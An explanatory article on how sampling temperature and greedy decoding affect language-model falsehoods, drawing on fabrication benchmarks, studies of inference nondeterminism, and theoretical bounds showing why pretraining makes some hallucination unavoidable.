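# Why language models state falsehoods at temperature zero, and whether built-in logic can stop them

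## How a language model chooses words, and what temperature does

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building an answer word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use models of this kind. They write fluently on nearly any subject, but some of what they write is false, such as a wrong date, an invented book or a court case that never took place. A falsehood that the model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

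Most systems choose each word at random, weighted by the scores the model gives the possible next words. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest words. At temperature zero, the system always picks the highest-scoring word, but many falsehoods remain. Some researchers want to deal with these by adding deterministic logical reasoning, so that answers follow by rule from stated facts. Judging that proposal requires knowing which errors come from the random choice and which were already in the scores.

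### From scores to words

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary the network produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that every value is positive and they all sum to one. Temperature adds a single step before this. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, the program divides every logit by a number T first. With z_i for the logit of token i and p_i for its probability, the formula is:

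p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over all the tokens j in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the division changes nothing.

In an invented example, the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". For simplicity, each city is one token and only three have any chance: Sydney with a logit of 3.0, Canberra (the correct answer) with 2.5, and Melbourne with 1.0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these logits are about 20.1, 12.2 and 2.7, which add up to 35.0, so Sydney's probability is 20.1/35.0, or 0.57. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way with different values of T.

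| Temperature | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A smaller T sharpens the distribution because it magnifies the gaps between logits. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the long sum and leaves exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so the ratio depends only on T and the gap between the two logits. Sydney's logit is 0.5 higher than Canberra's, which makes Sydney 1.6 times as likely at T = 1, 2.7 times as likely at T = 0.5, and nearly 150 times as likely at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and the top token takes all the probability. (If two tokens tie exactly for first place, they share it.) The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to skip the draw and take the highest-scoring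 token, which is called greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but this does not always produce the most likely sentence. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while a second opening word has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first sequence, with probability 0.30, and misses the second, with probability 0.36. Jurafsky and Martin report that greedy output is generic and often repetitive, which is why most systems sample instead.

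Temperature cannot change the order of the candidates, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. A wrong answer in first place therefore stays there at every setting. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, among adjustments that apply a linear map to the logits, temperature is the only one that never changes which answer comes first. In the Australian example, no value of T raises Canberra's probability above about 0.36 or puts it ahead of Sydney.

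The name "temperature" comes from physics. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a physical system is in each of its possible states. Low-energy states are more likely, and cooling the system makes them more likely still. If we treat each token as a state whose energy is minus its logit, the formula above is the Boltzmann formula. Low energy here means only a high score, so the analogy does not imply that the output is true. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traces the study of temperature-based sampling back to work by Ackley and colleagues in 1985. Mattei and Loureiro note that the statistician David Cox had used the same one-number rescaling in 1958 to test whether predicted probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. In tensor logic, a language that Pedro Domingos proposed in 2025 for joining neural networks to logic, "temperature"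 is a different number that controls steps of inference.

Users can no longer set the temperature on several commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the parameter unless they have set reasoning effort (roughly, how much working the model generates before it answers) to "none", and GPT-6 Astra does not offer "none". Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any value but the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page warns that custom values have no effect. People can still set the temperature on models they run on their own machines. Whether or not users can change the setting, some rule has to pick a token from the scores, and a rule that always picks the top-scoring token will pick a falsehood if the falsehood has the top score.

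### Which errors temperature zero removes

Lowering the temperature does get rid of one kind of error. In most contexts, a great many tokens make no sense as the next word. Each has a tiny probability, but together they add up. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model with a 3% chance of drawing an implausible token at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.97^500, which is almost certain. Greedy decoding reduces this chance to zero, provided the implausible tokens score below the sensible ones. In the Australian example, Melbourne is the error of this kind, appearing 8% of the time at T = 1 and never at T = 0.

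Sydney is the other kind of error, where the false answer has the highest score. At T = 1 the model still draws the right answer by chance about a third of the time. Lowering the temperature to zero removes that chance and raises the error rate on this question from 65% to 100%. If the logits of Sydney and Canberra were swapped, the same change would lower the error rate from 43% to 0%. Temperature zero therefore prevents errors that come from drawing an unlikely token, but makes the model repeat errors where a falsehood scores highest. The repetition is almost exact, though hosted models can vary a little even at temperature zero, and it is not evidence that the answer is true.

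There is still a respectable argument that greedy decoding is the more truthful choice. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, point out that by standard decision theory, taking the most probable token gives the lowest chance of error, provided the model's probabilities are good estimates. One way to state this condition is that the model is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. If a model is calibrated on a large set of questions, and its top three answers to each get 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, greedy decoding is right on 57% of the questions. Sampling is right only when it draws the true answer, and the chance of that is the sum of the squared probabilities, a little over 45%. But greedy decoding is wrong on the same 43% of the questions every time, and the capital of Australia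 may well be one of them. People who disagree about whether low temperature "reduces hallucination" may be thinking of different facts, one side of the lower average error and the other of the repeated mistakes.

A small test in the same article shows both kinds of error. Fingscheidt and his co-authors asked a small Llama 3 model which river flows through Braunschweig. The correct answer is the Oker. They held the temperature at 0.8 and instead restricted the draw by barring every token below a minimum probability. With no minimum, the model answered "Ocker", which is not a river. With a minimum of 6%, it answered "Oste", a real river in the region but the wrong one. With 15%, it named the Oder, also real and also wrong, and then added that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. Raising the minimum removed the misspelling but not the factual error. Fingscheidt and colleagues read the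 last answer as a trend towards truthfulness, because the model contradicted its own mistake. That seems generous, since they appear to have only one answer per setting and none contained the word "Oker".

*The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, reports what Qwen3 14B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, wrote about the history of the tongue twister "She sells sea shells by the sea shore". One answer at T = 0.2 was suitably cautious. Another at the same temperature traced the phrase to *The Rhyme Book* (1872) by Mary Martha Haines, a book the model had made up, and credited the novelist Terry Pratchett with making it popular. The phrase actually goes back at least to an elocution manual of 1855. Answers at 0.7 and 1.4 added other imaginary authors and a false link to Lewis Carroll. Across roughly eleven answers, fabrications appeared at every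 temperature. When the same model explained where the Japanese name Kannon comes from, the core of the explanation was correct at all three settings. These are a few outputs from one model, and 0.2 is not zero, so they work better as an illustration than as a measurement. They do fit the arithmetic, since a higher temperature did little harm when the right answer scored far above the alternatives, and a lower one only narrowed the range of fabrications when the model had no good answer.

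### What counts as a hallucination

The term "hallucination" came to language models from machine translation, where researchers used it for fluent output that had little connection to the source sentence. People now use it for almost any confident error, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This broad sense covers at least two things that are worth distinguishing.

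*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two kinds, factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world or cannot be checked against them. In one example, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. In another, a model says that building the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with something in the conversation. For example, a user supplies a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges. The survey also counts answers that ignore the instruction and answers that contradict their own reasoning, such as a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that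 x = 3.

Two older terms describe hallucinations only in relation to the supplied text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text, and an extrinsic one adds something the text cannot confirm. In *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Brunello (2026) uses the example of a source that describes apples as green, yellow or red. Given that source, "The apples could only be blue" is an intrinsic hallucination, and "All apples are delicious!" is an extrinsic one, even if the reader agrees with it.

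An answer can be faithful to its source and still be factually false. If a document names Sydney as the capital of Australia and a model is asked which capital the document gives, "Sydney" is a faithful answer, even though the capital is Canberra. Any method that ties a model more tightly to its source text, or to a set of given facts, directly improves faithfulness, but it improves factuality only as far as the source is true. Brunello adds that the field has no agreed quantitative definition of hallucination, so two published hallucination rates may measure different things.

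"Hallucination" remains the common term, though some writers object that it implies a mind that perceives things. Others prefer "confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail and no intent to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 for "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without caring whether what one says is true.

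A model can also avoid a falsehood by abstaining, for instance by answering "I don't know". Abstaining would be reasonable in the Australian example, since the leading candidate had only a 57% chance. But the reader doesn't see that figure, because greedy decoding prints the same "Sydney" whether its score was 0.57 or 0.99. No choice of T will make it print "I don't know" instead unless those words already had the highest scores.

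## What measurements show when temperature is set to zero

Whether temperature zero helps overall depends on how often real models rank a falsehood first, which has to be measured rather than calculated. Researchers have given models the same questions at several temperatures and found that the number of false answers barely changes.

### Questions about supplied documents

The largest experiment of this kind, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions about documents included in the prompt. To avoid documents the models might have seen in training, Roig used a program to fill a database with made-up facts and write documents from it using templates. Every question therefore had a known answer, and a program could mark the responses.

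Some of the questions were traps that asked about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The correct response is to say that the information is not there. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong.

Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs per configuration. All 35 models worked with about 32,000 tokens of text (32K), 26 of them also with 128K, and 11 with 200K as well. The runs used 172 billion tokens in total, though over 99% were input, mostly the same documents read repeatedly.

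At 32K the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. Roig puts the top tier at 5% to 7% and the median model at about 25%. At 200K no model stayed below 10%. These figures flatter the models, because each one got whichever temperature and hardware gave it the lowest rate. For seven models Roig also gives the rate at exactly zero, measured on Nvidia and AMD chips:

| Model | Fabrication at temperature zero (two kinds of chip) | Lowest fabrication at any temperature |
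|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.6% and 1.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 5.7% and 3.4% | 3.4% |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.7% and 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 14.9% and 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.8% and 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, compressed version | 25.3% and 24.3% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.9% and 28.6% | 26.5% |

The best temperature setting never improves on zero by as much as three points, and part of that gap is luck, because picking the lowest of several noisy results exaggerates the improvement. DeepSeek V3 fabricated answers to more than a quarter of the trap questions at every temperature Roig tried.

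Roig also counted how often zero was the best of the four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Grounding is accuracy on facts stated in a single document, and aggregation is accuracy on questions that require counting or comparing across several documents. Faithfulness combines the grounding questions with the traps.

| Measure | Zero was best | A higher temperature was best |
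|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Faithfulness | 54% | 46% |
| Grounding | 47% | 53% |
| Fabrication | 47% | 53% |
| Aggregation | 57% | 43% |

From the fabrication row, Roig concludes that a policy of always using zero can increase hallucination for most models.

The figures don't fully support that, because the right-hand column pools three temperatures. If temperature made no difference, zero would win only about a quarter of the time, so at 47% it may well still be the best single choice. Many of the wins may also be noise. At temperature zero, Qwen3 235B fabricated 24.01% of the time on one Nvidia server and 21.63% on another with the same chips and settings.

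In Roig's tests, temperature affected accuracy much less than the choice of model or the context length. At a context length of 32K, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about two points, though it reached nearly nine for one small Llama model. The gap between the best and worst models was more than 70 points. Increasing the context from 32K to 128K lowered the median model's accuracy by about 10 points. Between 32K and 200K, GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate rose from 7% to 70%, while Qwen3 Next's rose from 7% to only 10%.

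Models that are equally good at finding facts can fabricate answers at very different rates. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the grounding questions correctly, but at their best settings GLM fabricated answers to 3% of the traps and Llama to 50%. Roig suspects that some developers train specifically against fabrication. The study tested only open-weight models on English documents written from templates, so its rates may not apply to other uses.

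### Answers without documents, and planted errors

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) included commercial models and supplied no documents. Its 950 opening questions cover law, academic research, medicine and programming, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judging system built on GPT-5-mini searches for the source, reads it, and marks the claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not fully support it. For programming, the system looks for software packages and functions that do not exist.

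Two models were tested at more than one temperature, both without web search. GLM-4.7's average hallucination rate was 77.1% at zero, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Claude Opus 4.5's was 60.0% at zero and 59.6% at 1. Rates for individual subjects varied more, but did not consistently rise or fall with temperature. On legal questions, GLM-4.7's rate was 67.7% at zero, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1. By comparison, giving Claude Opus 4.5 web search roughly halved its average, to 30.2%.

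The rates are this high because the questions are hard and claims count as false even when their sources partly support them, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the model states falsehoods in everyday use. The comparison covers only totals, so the model may have made different false claims at each temperature. But the total did not fall at temperature zero, and it should have if random draws caused a large share of the errors.

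Fan and colleagues cite a similar result from a medical experiment that Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published in 2025. Physicians wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one false detail, such as a made-up disease or laboratory value. According to Medical Economics (2025), six models at their default settings repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 83% of cases. Adding a warning to the prompt cut GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. According to Fan and colleagues' summary, setting the temperature to zero produced no significant reduction.

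The contrast between the two remedies fits how they affect the logits. A warning is part of the network's input, so it changes the logits and can put a different answer first, whereas temperature only rescales the logits afterwards.

### Why a higher temperature sometimes lowers fabrication

In about half of Roig's comparisons, some higher temperature produced less fabrication than zero did. Noise explains some of these cases, but greedy decoding can also cause the effect systematically. It picks the single most likely next token, and a refusal can begin in many different ways, so it can start a fabricated answer even when a refusal is more likely overall.

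As an invented example, suppose a trap question asks for the salary of an employee who does not exist. The model gives one made-up salary a probability of 0.30. The tokens "There", "The" and "No", which each begin a refusal, have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. At T = 1, the model declines 70% of the time. With greedy decoding, it gives the made-up salary every time, because no single refusal token is as probable.

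The opposite can happen just as easily. If one refusal has probability 0.30 and the other 0.70 is spread thinly over many made-up salaries, greedy decoding always declines and sampling usually fabricates. The most probable token need not belong to the most probable answer, which also limits the decision-theory argument for greedy decoding. Roig does not report token probabilities, so attributing the measured rates to either pattern is conjecture.

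Roig's explanation concerns a different failure, in which the model repeats itself until it reaches the maximum length. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its answers at temperature zero and 2% at T = 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200K, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%. Roig reasons that once repeating a phrase makes another repetition the most likely continuation, greedy decoding cannot escape the loop, but random sampling can. This is plausible, and the rates fell steadily as temperature rose in eight of the ten affected models, but Roig did not test the mechanism. Loops alone cannot explain the fabrication rates, because repeating text endlessly is different from making up an answer.

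In guidance quoted by Fan and colleagues, Google also advises against lowering Gemini 3's temperature from its default of 1.0, because the model's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in mathematics. The quoted advice includes no measurements.

### Models that do not accept the setting

Other models restrict the temperature setting too, as GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash do. Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's cloud service, the earlier Claude Fable 5 accepts only 1.0 or no value, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

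The restriction goes back at least to GPT-5. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, includes the error message returned for a temperature of 0.2: "Only the default (1) value is supported." In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user posted a table that lists GPT-5.2 as an exception because it accepts a temperature when its reasoning is switched off.

OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that the service, which passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores any temperature sent to Claude 5 Sonnet. A program written to run at zero would instead run at the default temperature, and without an error message, its developer might never notice.

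These restrictions also limit the evidence. The newest commercial model in the comparisons above is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Outside researchers cannot repeat the test on models that fix the temperature, so only Anthropic can measure whether setting it to zero would help Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

The same prompt often produces different answers at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a Qwen3 235B model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York"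 and eight with "New York City".

The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. A network computes its logits from many such sums, so a change in order can shift the logits slightly.

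Thinking Machines Lab shows that the parallel design of graphics chips is not the main reason outputs vary at temperature zero. Many engineers had blamed that design, on the theory that thousands of calculations finish in an unpredictable order. But when the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results matched to the last bit. A typical server also returns exactly the same output when it receives exactly the same set of requests.

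The set of requests being processed changes between runs. To use the chip efficiently, a server processes prompts from many users together in a batch. Each of the chip's cores can compute a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but some cores would be idle when it is small, so the software may split a sum into parts, compute them on different cores and combine the results. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. Users can't control how many other people are sending prompts, so the same question can produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is.

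Rounding differences usually do no harm. In the Australian example, Sydney leads Canberra by 0.5, far more than a normal rounding difference. But a long answer involves hundreds of choices, and where two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which one ranks first. The network then computes the next token from different text, and the two answers can become increasingly different.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics chips, like batch size, change answers under greedy decoding. The effect is strongest in models that write out long reasoning, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the subsequent chain of thought and the model's measured accuracy.

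Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by rewriting the three kinds of operation that involve long sums, so that each sum follows the same order however many requests are batched together. With these replacements, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running models, built on the same method.

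Repeatable output helps anyone who has to trace a fault or compare two versions of a model, but it has no bearing on whether the output is true. In the Feynman case both continuations were correct, since Queens is part of New York City. If the near-tie had been between a right and a wrong birthplace, the standard software would have produced some of each, and the deterministic version would have produced the same one 1,000 times, with the rounding of the sums determining which.

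This may well be why the two Nvidia servers in Roig's study gave different fabrication rates, although Roig did not trace the cause. A fixed order of addition could make two such servers produce the same fabrication rate, but that would be no reason to expect a lower one.

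## Why the most probable answer can be false

Greedy decoding outputs a falsehood whenever the falsehood has the highest score, and a network's scores come from training. The first and longest stage, pretraining, fits the network to an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it an assistant that follows instructions. Pretraining alone is enough to give false statements a high probability, even if every sentence in the collection is true.

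### What pretraining optimises

At each position in the training text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The program looks up the token that really came next and charges a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The program then adjusts the network to make the penalty slightly smaller and moves on. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document. If p is the distribution of real documents and q is the model's distribution, pretraining minimises

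L(q) = the average of −log q(x), over documents x drawn from p

This quantity, the cross-entropy loss, is lowest when q equals p. The formula contains no term for truth, so a true sentence gets a higher probability than a false one only to the extent that people write it more often.

Even when the training text is true, predicting text well is different from writing truthfully. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People often post things like this, so a good predictor has to give such sentences, taken together, a fair amount of probability. A phone keyboard that uses the model should also suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes the whole sentence, it has to fill in a person, a restaurant and a day, and nearly every combination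 makes the sentence false.

A model that always answers "I don't know" states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only copies documents from an error-free collection. Both predict new text badly, so pretraining leads away from them. A model with q exactly equal to p would also make no errors, but learning p exactly would take an impossible amount of text. A proof that pretraining causes errors therefore has to rely on the model predicting fairly well and on its training text being limited.

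### From generating text to classifying it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that writes only valid statements must in effect reject all the invalid ones. If its probabilities don't separate valid statements from invalid ones, some of what it writes will be false.

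Suppose a finite set of plausible statements contains V valid statements and E errors, and the training text contains only valid statements. The model's generation error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the errors.

Now set up a classification test. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random with equal chances. Any language model can serve as the classifier: label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and "error" otherwise. Write err_class for the share of wrong labels. Then for any model at all,

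err ≥ 2 × err_class − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration in a way explained below.

The proof covers the two ways a label can be wrong. In the first, an error is mislabelled because the model writes it with probability above 1/E. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, because E errors share half of it equally. Mislabelled errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_class.

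The other possibility is a valid statement with a probability of 1/E or less. Suppose such statements make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, statements with probabilities this low also make up about 20% of its output. Very little of that 20% can be valid, since there are only V valid statements and each one in this group has a probability of at most 1/E, for a total of at most V/E. The rest must be errors.

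The classification term, err_class, depends on the subject. It is close to zero for spelling, because correct spelling follows patterns that a good model learns. For facts with no pattern behind them, the classifier may do no better than a coin toss, so the bound approaches 100%.

V/E is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For example, a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, leaving out 29 February. On a true-or-false question, V/E equals 1 and the bound is useless, though Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

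The last term, δ, concerns the statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E. It is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of real text. This is a weak form of calibration that compares the model's probabilities with frequencies in text, whereas a weather forecaster's calibration compares the forecast probabilities with how often it rains.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by s, then rescale so that the total is still one, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ at s = 1. So if δ is not zero, some small change in s would lower the loss, and training will usually find that change if the network is flexible enough to make it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well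 calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was much less so. Post-training can therefore reduce errors by giving up calibration, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models works against this.

Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 800 people perfectly, and for another 200 it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Users ask about all 1,000 equally often. For questions, the bound uses the number of right and wrong answers to a single question, here 1 and 364, so V/E and the threshold are both 1/364. Each date for an unknown person gets 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects 200 true dates. That is a fifth of the valid half of the test, which makes err_class 10%. Since δ is zero, the bound is 20% minus 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

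### Facts that appear only once

For a real model, nobody knows what share of questions concern facts missing from the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a share, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The number of items that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample, estimates the chance that the next item will be new. This works because an item taken out of the sample at random is new compared with the rest exactly when it appeared only once.

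Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to prove that a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, minus miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. They assumed that each document contains at most one fact, that all the training text is true, and that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. They also assumed that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. The result depends most on this last assumption, which is reasonable for birthdays and lunches but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

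The 2025 proof recovers this result and extends it to questions and to replies of "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the whole collection, and let E be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds only approximately, and only with plenty of data. If δ is zero, their formula gives a minimum error rate of about 19% with a billion birthday examples. With a million, the minimum is less than 8%, because the sampling term subtracts nearly 12 percentage points.

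The guaranteed errors concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere in the text. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, and their share only estimates how often users will ask about people whose birthdays are missing. That estimate assumes users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them. The error rate will be lower if they ask mostly about celebrities and higher if they ask about their neighbours.

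Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the errors, since a calibrated model gives that reply only about as often as it appears in the text. The lower bound on errors also cannot be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about s. It memorises every date in the text. For people whose dates are not there, it either answers "I don't know", at the rate found in the text, or picks a date at random.

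The result also predicts few errors of this kind on facts that appear often in training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, gives the example of country capitals, which appear often in training text and which models rarely get wrong. If a model ranked Sydney above Canberra as the capital of Australia, the error would need another explanation.

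Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on simple models small enough to control completely. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models predicted each field from only the previous one. By changing how often records repeated, Miao and Kearns raised the share of records that appeared only once from 0% to 100%, and the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% rate when every record appeared once is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

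### What changes at temperature zero

These theorems cover any distribution over answers, and greedy decoding produces one too, with all the probability on a single answer. But this distribution is badly calibrated, and δ absorbs the difference. In the example of the 1,000 people, suppose the program always takes the top date, choosing among the 200 unknown people's dates by whatever tiny difference puts one ahead:

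| | Sampling at T = 1 | Always the top date |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the classification error | 20% | 20% |
| V/E | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| δ | 0% | 19.9% |
| Guaranteed minimum error | 19.7% | none |
| Actual error | 19.9% | 19.9% |

δ is so large because every answer in the right-hand column has a probability above the threshold, while only about 80% of true answers do. With δ this large, the theorem no longer guarantees any errors, although the model still makes them. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model must hallucinate at temperature zero, even though the model in this example does.

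Choosing the most probable answer can sometimes avoid falsehoods. Suppose 10% of the replies to birthday questions in the training text are "I don't know". For a person the text never mentions, a calibrated model gives that reply a probability of 10% and each date about 0.25%. "I don't know" is then about 40 times as likely as any date, so a program that picked the most probable whole answer would make no errors on these people.

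With greedy decoding, however, the result depends on how the replies are worded, as in the earlier example of the employee's salary. If every reply that contains a date begins "The birthday is", that opening has a probability of 90%, and only dates can follow it.

Once a model does give a date for someone whose birthday it never learned, the error rate no longer depends on calibration. Kalai and colleagues use the reason as a step in their proof. The model's output cannot depend on an answer that was missing from its training text, so we can imagine drawing the true birthday at random after training has finished. Whichever date the model ranks first, the draw matches it about once in 365 times. Lowering the temperature has no effect on those odds, and neither does any other rule for choosing the date. (Real births are not spread evenly over the year, and a name can hint at a season, so a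 good guess might do slightly better.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Greedy decoding would have given the same date almost every time, so a user would have lost the most obvious sign that the model was guessing.

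The bound for multiple choice confirms the arithmetic. If each question has C possible answers, exactly one of them valid, and the model cannot abstain, then for some choice of threshold

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × err_class

The bound has no calibration term, so it applies to greedy decoding unchanged. With C = 365 and a classification error of 10%, it gives 19.9%, the same as the actual error in the table.

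Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a more general result that doesn't require calibration. They consider the probability a model gives to statements outside its training text, and keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that nothing distinguishes unseen true statements from unseen false ones. Because nearly all unseen statements are false, a model that spreads this probability widely puts nearly all of it on falsehoods, and a model that concentrates it on one statement, as greedy decoding does, has almost certainly picked a false one. In their framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by giving no probability to anything outside the training text. The framework is harsh because it counts as fact only what the source of the text could produce, and because its second assumption rules out learning a rule that extends to new cases.

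A second experiment by Miao and Kearns compares what a model writes freely with its most likely answer to a question. They trained several older language models on invented biographies. They deliberately made one of them, T5-Small, overconfident about some people by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. When the model wrote biographies freely, its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. But when they asked for a particular fact and took the most likely completion, the error rate stayed about the same. A model that chooses its own subject can state fewer falsehoods by writing about familiar people, but this doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. The method also didn't transfer well to two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating biographies late in training made their hallucination worse, and repeating them early reduced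 it by only 8% to 10%.

Outside these controlled settings, greedy decoding sometimes has a small advantage. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 34% for greedy decoding and 36% for ordinary sampling in a small model that answers questions about pictures. Roig found a difference of about the same size with documents.

### Errors and old facts in the training text

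The theorems assume that the training text is true, but real collections contain falsehoods. If a mistake is common enough, pretraining teaches it like any other regularity. Suppose 60 of every 100 sentences naming Australia's capital give Sydney and 40 give Canberra. The loss is lowest when the model assigns Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4, so at temperature zero it always answers Sydney. More text from the same sources would only bring the model's estimate for Sydney closer to 0.6.

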